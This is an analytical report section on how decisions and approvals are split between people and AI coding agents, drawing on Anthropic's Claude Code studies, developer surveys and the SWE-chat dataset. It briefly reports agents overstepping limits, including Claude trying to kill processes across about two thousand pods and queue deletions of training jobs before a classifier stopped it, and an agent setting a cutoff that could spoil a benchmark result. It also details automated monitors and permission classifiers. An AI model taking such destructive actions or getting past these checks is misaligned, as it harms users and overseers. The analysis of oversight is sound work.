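Asking a model to make such fine distinctions is risky, as Anthropic has acknowledged. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside institutions studied usage through the company's privacy-preserving analysis tool. Claude's answers were sensitive to how researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will make a judgment about every conversation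 if the question requires one, even with almost no evidence. For example, if asked about a user's attitude to running, it might infer dislike from a request for book recommendations. The company removed one question from a pilot study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

These warnings come from a separate project and don't show that the decision classifier made the same errors, but the checks on the classifier are limited. More than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes in the automatic records. This is good evidence for the labels describing the kind of work, but the records don't show who chose the approach. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. That is a fairly low threshold, especially since two models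 can make the same mistake. The company suggests that human labels may not be a reliable standard either, because the sessions can be too long and complex for people to label well.

The finding that users make a larger share of planning decisions than of execution decisions is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because the classifier would have to be badly wrong to reverse a gap as large as 70% to 20%. However, the way people use coding agents almost guarantees some gap. A user has to say what she wants before the session can start, and Claude usually has to choose commands and edits to carry out the request. The 30% of planning decisions credited to Claude is the more informative figure, but it is also where a modest error would matter most.

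The 70% figure also covers only people in conversation with the agent. Anthropic excluded Claude Code sessions run through third-party code editors and software development kits, and sessions in which the user gives a single prompt and the agent runs without further conversation. Much of this use is automated, with Claude Code built into a larger program, and Anthropic couldn't see the whole session even when a person was present. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it excluded is a substantial share of activity. Nobody makes planning decisions during an automated run, although someone may have made important ones when setting up the system. The figure for all coding agents could therefore be quite different.

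The study also does not single out AI researchers. Anthropic inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions, using 23 broad groups. Computer and mathematical occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance, arts and media, management, and science. A person training a language model would fall into the same group as a person building a shop's website. The researcher probably does more planning that never appears in the transcript, because she has to decide which experiments are worth running before she asks for code.

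The 70% and 20% figures also cover all seven months together, so they don't show whether users gave up planning decisions as models improved. Over that time, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. If users make more of the planning decisions in analysis than in debugging, their average share could rise without anyone changing how they work with Claude. Detecting a change in how users delegate planning would require comparing the shares month by month within the same kind of work.

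### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic reports that, in one of the outside studies in its pilot, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's general chat service. This is close to the 70% figure, but it counts conversations instead of decisions and comes from a different product. Like the 70% figure, it relies on Claude's labels. The lab also found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, so people can direct the work and still give Claude important parts of it. METR received data on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations in the same pilot, but is using them to estimate how much time the agent saves.

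Researchers need public transcripts for a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's private ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers chose to install Entire.io, a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they commit (save to the project's history). About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

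SWE-chat records who wrote each line of committed code, but it doesn't measure who made what share of the planning and execution decisions. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code in 41% of sessions, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding", and people wrote all of it in 25%. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in the final months of an eight-month period.

Users can keep control of the work even when the agent writes all the code. They pushed back on the agent's output after about 46% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure, and the rate was similar whether or not the agent wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues also had a model sort sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and correct the agent in detail, while "vague requesters" leave tasks underspecified and let the agent decide. Nitpickers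 were the most common type, even in vibe coding sessions, where they made up 37%. Anthropic similarly found that people can do most of the planning while Claude does most of the execution. But Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so it probably settled many of the details that users left open.

Developers also made many decisions about whether the agents' work was good enough. Only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits, mainly because people decided not to commit the rest. The figure was 65% in vibe coding sessions. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the agent's code was better or that users checked it less carefully.

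The dataset gives another reason to take execution decisions seriously. An automatic scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. Some were SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let text from a user run as a database command. How a program builds its database commands is an execution decision, but a mistake there can expose all its users' data. The comparison can't establish that the agent caused the difference, because people may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects.

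Researchers could test Anthropic's method more directly by running its decision classifier on SWE-chat and comparing the results with human judgments of who made each decision. Anthropic has already used SWE-chat sessions to illustrate its ratings of expertise and success. Baumann and colleagues tested several models against labels from human experts before choosing one for each task, and their human annotators showed moderate to high agreement. This suggests that people can label coding sessions usefully, though deciding who made each choice may be harder than rating a session's success. Other researchers have also reused the transcripts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another public source.

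Such a test would still provide little evidence about AI companies. SWE-chat covers open-source developers who were willing to publish their conversations with an agent, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. An engineer working on a company's unreleased model could hardly take part.

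## Who decides whether the AI's work may go ahead?

An agent's work can need approval before the agent runs a command or edits a file, and again before its finished code is merged into the code that everyone else uses. Automated checks now handle much of the approval that people used to do at both points. Approving something requires judgment, even if the work itself was pure execution, because it means deciding that the work is good enough, or at least safe enough, to take effect.

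### Approving each step or watching the run

By default, Claude Code originally required users to approve every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". Users could also turn the permission prompts off.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with 750 sessions used full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

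The rise in automatic approval could mean less oversight, since the share of sessions in which nobody checks the agent's actions beforehand has doubled. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people move from approving each step to monitoring the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users who see every command in advance can refuse the bad ones, so they have little need to interrupt.

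The rise in interruptions only partly supports Anthropic's explanation. Claude sorted a large sample of interruptions by cause, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is what an attentive monitor would do. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The interruption rate also leaves out refusals at prompts. Someone who used to refuse three bad commands and now interrupts three times has a higher interruption rate but no more control. She may even have less control, because an interruption can redirect a mistaken approach but may come too late to stop a file from being deleted.

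The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambition contributed as well as better models. Few people probably watch an agent continuously for 45 minutes, so monitoring those runs may mostly mean reading the result.

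Checking each step also becomes less practical as a job gets longer. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier that labeled the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The agent has some influence over when people decide. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping lets users make decisions they might otherwise have missed, but this depends on Claude recognising which choices are worth raising. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

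### Automatic approval becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making step-by-step approval the default for most individual users and small teams. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use a classifier instead from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Large organisations and API customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

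In auto mode, the classifier checks each action before it runs and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Users can also write rules for actions that the classifier must never allow, so they still make some approval decisions in advance, for whole categories of action.

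Anthropic's first argument for the change is that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence by itself, because if 98 of every 100 prompts were for harmless commands, even a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them. It is more informative that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This fits the finding that users make about 70% of planning decisions but few execution decisions. However, users often reject a plan because they want something different, and that is easier to notice than danger.

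Many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode would add a check to those sessions.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger when they do see a prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of disagreement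 between testers and classifier, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. About one dangerous command in ten would have got past both.

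The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than an engineer whose agent can reach a live training cluster. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

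A classifier's catch rate should also be read alongside its false alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, so at most that share had a false alarm. Gusto is one company, and Anthropic chose it as a success story.

Evidence from real work also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer approval prompts, since it reports that auto mode users in its business plans ship about 25% more code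 changes. Even so, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that the classifier catches obviously dangerous commands better than people clicking through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

But danger is only one reason to refuse an action. In the benchmark investigation, the agent set a maximum answer length that could cut off the new model's longer solutions. That wasn't destructive or irreversible, so a classifier that looks for harmful actions would probably have allowed it. An approval prompt would at least have shown the researcher that line of code, although she might well have clicked past it. Anthropic's experiment measured how well people and the classifier spot dangerous commands, not whether people notice harmless-looking choices that would spoil a result.

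### How much reaches a person at Anthropic

Auto mode is also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, where mistakes can directly affect AI research. Anthropic reports that in one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units that run programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran.

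According to Anthropic's September 2026 figures, reported by Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

A second system reviews the transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and around 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000. If both figures describe the same period, the system covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees about one in every one to two million through this route.

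Human oversight at Anthropic also includes engineers looking at the work of agents they have launched. But those engineers may notice only what concerns their own task, so one purpose of the monitoring is to find problems that develop across many agents. People cannot read 100,000 transcripts a week in any depth, so automated systems have to select the cases for people to review. People may never see a problem that those systems rank too low.

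It is hard to tell from these numbers how well this works. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitor misses many of them. The 50 weekly cases could be all the serious ones, or as many as the reviewers have time for. Planting known bad actions among the agents' real ones, as in the permission experiment, would give a better estimate of how many get through. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could make such a test more credible.

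### Automated review of code at Anthropic

Engineers normally propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which shows what they want to add or remove. Someone else reviews it, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it before it merges. This check comes later than a permission prompt and is broader, because the reviewer sees the finished change and can consider whether it is a good idea.

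At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a retrospective test of this tool. Anthropic found that if the tool had checked every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached the live service.

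These bugs had all got past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them suggests that the tool would have been a useful addition to those checks. But it would still have missed the other two thirds, and the test provides little evidence about whether it could replace a human reviewer, who may have caught many other bugs that never caused an incident.

The result is also hard to apply to current work. Anthropic presents the test as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers had missed, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. When Claude reviews its own code, it may repeat the misunderstanding it had when writing it, just as it may when it writes tests for that code. Its catch rate could therefore be lower on its own code, and past incidents in code by human engineers can't be used to estimate how much lower.

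Anthropic has a strong incentive to automate review. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already the bottleneck inside the company.

### One company that doubled its output

The best evidence of what happens to review under this pressure comes from a different company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The company did not limit use of its AI coding tools. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

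By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of people reviewing them to only 1.5 times, with automated review making up much of the difference.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
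| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and people reviewed more than twice as many as before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. The reviews people did also became less detailed. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, though some of those approvals may still have followed a careful reading.

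People don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code more lightly than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the goal was set, the AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company kept up mainly by letting more work bypass human reviewers, and late in the period it introduced automatic approval for some changes.

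He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because the people and tools deciding what to merge had changed. A more lenient reviewer would keep the rate high by letting bad code through.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after merging. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored work soon afterwards. In the week after such a change merged, the developer was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by almost the same amount. These developers seem to have been busier in general, and there was no sign of unusually frequent repairs.

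These results are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't show that automated review is as good as human review, because a revert happens only if someone notices a problem and traces it to a particular change. For example, an automated reviewer might pass a data-cleaning script that silently drops long documents. Nothing would crash, so nobody would revert the change, and a model trained on the data would be slightly worse at reading long documents without anyone knowing why. If people read less of the code, they may also find fewer of the faults that lead to reverts. He et al. accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

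The company is also unusually enthusiastic about AI, and it builds business software, although some of its products include AI features. But open-source projects show some of the same pressures. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project's code got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for work that people wrote without AI.

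### Approving work without understanding it

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that code output rose in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line fell. The rate of comments was far lower for automated accounts that submit work in bulk. This is only rough evidence that reviewers paid less attention, because comments per line would also fall if AI wrote longer code for the same job.

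Bodkin and colleagues also collected statements from staff at AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption in which, by their summary, automated reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. A few public statements can't establish how common this is, and people who post about their use of AI may rely on it more than their colleagues do.

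Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. That goes too far for routine changes, where a good automated test can justify approving code nobody has read. Their argument is more persuasive for a change to how a company trains its models, because nobody may know which tests would reveal a mistake. They propose an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent examiner without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The examiners would expect them to understand the design, the code's behaviour and how they did the work, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, which often nobody knows.

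The audits are still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet on how many teams would pass. They would sample only some of the work, and engineers might learn to explain a change well without having noticed its faults. But the audits would measure whether people knew what they were approving, which approval rates, merge rates and counts of blocked actions do not measure.

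## What do software engineers at other companies delegate?

Software engineers outside the AI companies mostly delegate writing and testing code. They are more reluctant to hand over system design, project planning and final release decisions. Between 2025 and 2026 they became willing to hand over much more of the coding, but very few trust AI with important decisions. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which are better at showing what engineers are willing to delegate than who makes the decisions in their daily work.

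### Which tasks developers rule out

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 49,000 of them took part in 2025. Stack Overflow (2025) listed 13 parts of a developer's workflow and asked respondents to choose one answer for each. They could say they already used AI for most or part of it, planned to within three to five years, or didn't plan to.

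According to Stack Overflow's summary, 76% of respondents didn't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring (putting a new version in front of users and watching how it runs), and 69% didn't plan to use it for project planning. These percentages are too high because Stack Overflow calculated them using only the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task. Among everyone who answered about deployment, the figure is about 65%. The table applies the same correction to other tasks.

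| Task | Already use AI for most or part of it | Don't plan to use AI | Published figure for "don't plan to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for answers | 59% | 16% | 20% |
| Writing code | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Testing code | 26% | 37% | 44% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 50% | 59% |
| Project planning | 16% | 59% | 69% |
| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 65% | 76% |

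The refusals are more informative than the acceptances. Someone who asks a chatbot to look over a project timetable can say she uses AI for planning, even if she ignores its advice, whereas refusing to use AI for planning rules out even asking for advice. However, some people probably ruled out tasks only because they aren't part of their job.

Developers seem to consider a task's stakes as well as how much judgment it requires when deciding what to delegate. Project planning is mostly judgment, while much of deployment is execution, such as running a known series of commands. But a deployment mistake can reach every user within minutes. Anthropic's engineers also delegated less when the stakes were high.

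JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked developers which activities they would be willing to leave to AI, and repeated the question a year later. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the 2026 sample as more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. The results below come from an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変”* (2026). For debugging, the article gives the share of developers who were not yet ready to leave it to AI, so the table shows 100% minus that share.

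| Willing to leave to AI | April–June 2025 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 38% | 60% |
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Debugging | 24% | 46% |
| Code review | 33% | 43% |

In 2025, developers were more willing to let AI review code than to let it write application logic, the code that carries out a program's main rules, such as when a customer qualifies for a refund. A year later, they were more willing to let it write this logic than to let it judge whether code is good enough. Willingness to delegate the writing had risen by 32 percentage points, compared with only 10 for the review.

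The comparison isn't perfectly fair because, according to @IT, the review question was about leaving review *completely* to AI, which is a stricter test. Companies may also adopt AI review faster than their developers' opinions change. At the business software company that He and colleagues studied, most pull requests were already getting an automated AI review by April 2026.

### Trust depends on being able to check

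In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it, including only 3% who trusted it highly. Distrust was 31% in 2024, according to Tech Brew, so it grew while use was also growing. It is less clear how far trust fell, because a Stack Overflow summary for business leaders (2025) gives two figures for trust, 29% (down from 40% in 2024) and 33%.

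People who used AI more also trusted it more. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience with the tools could build trust, or people who already trusted them could be using them more often.

Stack Overflow asked about trust differently in its 2026 survey. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that the survey collected 30,903 valid responses between 23 June and 5 August. Almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% were willing to trust it for important decisions.

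The survey asked about trust differently in 2026, so the increase from 33% to nearly half doesn't show that trust rose. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can check it, without having changed her mind. Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In both years the respondents were volunteers, whom Stack Overflow reached mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list.

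The 6.6% figure comes from the closest thing in these surveys to a direct question about judgment. "Important decisions" is vague, and one person may have thought of choosing a database while another thought of approving a release, but wording alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for such a low figure. The figure measures trust, though, and people can let a tool they don't trust decide something by not checking its work.

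Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. In *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' skepticism now acts as a "critical safeguard", but this is only true if skeptical developers check the work.

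Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, and the 52% who don't "always" check would include a developer who skips the check only on a one-line change to a comment. But distrust clearly doesn't stop people from using AI where mistakes are serious. In the same survey, 88% used it for prototypes, 73% for software that customers use and 58% for mission-critical services.

Developers also limit what agents can do unsupervised. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the 2025 survey. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely autonomously, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

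This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that most Claude Code users had at some point turned off some or all permission prompts. But someone who has done that once may still watch most of their sessions. The two groups also used different tools, with GitHub Copilot the most common choice in Stack Overflow's poll. Some people who say they "block" unapproved changes may mean only that they never changed the default setting.

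### Why Microsoft's developers keep some of their work

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of explanations from Microsoft developers in *AI Where It Matters*. In July 2025, they emailed a survey to 8,000 of the company's developers, chosen at random. They received 1,193 responses and kept 860 after removing incomplete or careless ones and those from people who had never used AI tools. The survey covered generative AI tools in general, not only agents, and included Copilot, Cursor, Claude and Microsoft's in-house tools.

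Developers rated the tasks in their own area of work on four qualities:

- **Value**, meaning how much the task matters.
- **Identity**, meaning how far it fits the person's interests and sense of who they are professionally.
- **Accountability**, meaning how much they would have to answer for the result.
- **Demands**, meaning how much mental effort it takes.

The developers also reported how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they used it. Choudhuri and colleagues then estimated how each quality related to openness and use, holding the other qualities and the developer's experience constant. The numbers below are in standard deviations. For example, when a developer rated a task's value one standard deviation higher, openness was 0.12 standard deviations higher.

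| Quality of the task | Openness to AI support | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demands | +0.12 | +0.09 |

These associations are modest, and they can't show that the qualities caused the behaviour. Developers were less open to AI support for work they identified with, yet they used AI more for it. They may use AI for parts of a task but resist giving it the whole. For example, someone who sees herself as a programmer may have AI write configuration files but want to write the interesting algorithm herself.

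Microsoft's developers used AI more for tasks they were accountable for, but in their written answers they insisted on making the final decision themselves. One said of code review that "my approval puts my name on it". They described AI as an extra check that might catch bugs or security problems. Their greater use of AI on these tasks doesn't contradict what Anthropic's engineers said about delegating low-stakes work, because using AI on a task is different from letting it decide.

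System design is the clearest case of a task that developers kept for themselves. Of those who rated it, 98% considered it valuable, and 91% considered it demanding, the highest share for any task. Developers generally wanted more help from AI with valuable and demanding tasks, but their openness to AI and their use of it were both below average for system design and for requirements engineering (working out what a system needs to do).

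Identity can't be the whole explanation, because developers identified with coding even more than with design (97% versus 91%), yet they were open to AI for coding and already used it heavily. Design differed in that they thought AI did it badly. They said design required deep knowledge of the field and a long-term vision, and one complained that AI tended to suggest old, familiar solutions when a modern one would work better.

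Survey answers about deployment depend heavily on the question asked. Most people in Stack Overflow's survey had no plans to use AI for deployment. Microsoft's developers wanted more help with deployment, monitoring and maintaining their working environments, but used AI relatively little for this work because they found the tools unreliable. They also wanted a person to approve anything that could affect a live system. The two findings are compatible, because a developer could welcome a dependable AI assistant for deployment without expecting to use one.

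Developers who build AI features into products were less interested in AI support for that work than for most other tasks. One enjoyed the craft, and another thought AI wasn't capable enough. Of the groups in the survey, theirs does the work closest to AI engineering, but adding a chatbot to an existing product is quite different from training a model.

Choudhuri and colleagues sent their interpretations to 371 participants, and the 62 who replied agreed with the interpretations. This gives some support to their reading of the written answers, though people who disagreed may have been less likely to reply. Everyone surveyed works for one company, which also sells AI coding tools. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) analyses the same survey for which tools developers want built, so it isn't independent evidence of these preferences.

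According to GitHub's *The new identity of a developer*, developers interviewed in 2023, before coding agents existed, wanted to keep AI away from decision-making and from writing code for whole tasks. They thought AI was unreliable for large pieces of work, and they saw writing code as central to who they were.

JetBrains' figures suggest that unreliability was the more important of the two reasons, at least for coding. Willingness to let AI write application logic nearly tripled in a year, and developers' sense of their profession probably doesn't change that fast. If so, developers may also keep design work for themselves only until they think AI is good at it. But system design depends more on knowledge that nobody has written down, so they may be slower to delegate it as models improve.

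### What people think AI could do

Beliefs about what AI could do are a poor measure of what people delegate. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, with five bands to choose from. It then linked the answers to records of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. The linked sample has about 9,700 people and excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions in that period.

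The response bands don't support The Decoder's headline about these results, which said that half of users thought AI could handle half their work. About 33% of respondents thought AI could do 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60 to 90%, and around 4% chose the top band. So 18% chose a band entirely above half. If the answers in the 30 to 60% band were spread evenly, about 29% of respondents would have thought AI could do half or more of their tasks.

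The question is also stricter than it appears in The Decoder's summary, because it includes the words "entirely on its own". It is about as strict as Anthropic's earlier question to its own staff about what they could "fully delegate", so looser wording is less likely to explain why Claude users gave higher answers. The models had improved by the time the users were asked, and the users did many different jobs.

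Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic doesn't report how they divided among the bands. It does compare respondents' answers with its earlier estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that it sees people doing with Claude. Respondents consistently said AI could do more than this. Part of the gap may come from the sample, since heavy users were more likely to be in it, and nobody does every task in their occupation. But people can also have good reasons to keep doing tasks they believe AI can do.

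Respondents who automated more of their sessions, giving little input after the first request, thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic points out that people may learn what AI can do by handing over whole tasks, or may hand over whole tasks because they already think AI can do them. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that requires judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about a particular situation.

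### What engineers hand over in practice

JetBrains came closer to measuring delegation by asking developers about the code they had produced at work in the past month. According to @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026), developers estimated on average that agents had generated about 47% of it entirely, and that they themselves had written 38% with AI's help and 27% without AI. These figures add up to 112% because developers answered in ranges and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range.

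Developers varied widely in how much they relied on AI to write code. About 22% said agents had generated more than 80% of their code, and 21% said they had written no code without AI. None of these figures measure who made the decisions behind the code.

A later JetBrains report suggests that many engineers who delegate coding to AI spend some of the time they save judging its output. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) describes the report as a survey of 28,945 developers. More than half of the working developers who used coding agents said agents had helped with over 60% of their development tasks in the past month. But 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

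Uber attributed more than 70% of its change requests to agents in a technical note of August 2026, as summarised by Libnanews. Requests vary greatly in size, so this doesn't mean that agents write 70% of Uber's code. Uber's agents also review code, deal with failed tests, analyse alerts and fix bugs. These tasks include much of the operational work that Microsoft's developers wanted help with in 2025 but didn't think the tools could do reliably. Agents still pass some cases to engineers, and people still approve some of the work. These are Uber's claims about its own systems, and nobody outside the company has evaluated them.

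Most of the evidence comes from asking engineers about their work rather than watching or recording them. Researchers at JetBrains (2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 software developers and compared the logs with a survey and follow-up interviews. They found that AI had changed developers' work in ways the developers often didn't notice. Developers' estimates of how much code agents write may therefore be wrong too, and their estimates of how many decisions agents make are probably even less accurate.

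In the public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users often corrected the agent and left much of its code out of their commits, which gives some support to what developers say about keeping control. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew. Engineers may be willing to check what agents do, but they can only do so if their employer leaves them time.

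### Why the studies disagree

Surveys differ widely on how many developers use agents. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 50% of respondents used them at least weekly. In JetBrains' survey from May to July, 90% did, and 68% used them daily, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026). Little of the gap is explained by Stack Overflow's inclusion of students, managers and academic researchers, because only 51% of its full-stack developers used agents at least weekly. Growth over a few months is also unlikely to explain all of it. The surveys probably reached different kinds of developers, and people may disagree about what counts as an agent now that most coding tools have some agent features.

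Studies disagree about whether senior developers rely on AI more than junior ones. At Microsoft, developers with more software engineering experience used AI slightly less. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47% of developers with over ten years' experience used AI daily, compared with 56% of those with one to five years, and the experienced group was the most distrustful of it. But in JetBrains' 2026 survey, senior developers delegated the most. Of those with at least six years' experience, 25% had agents generate more than 80% of their code, compared with 17% of those with three to five years and 18% of those with one or two.

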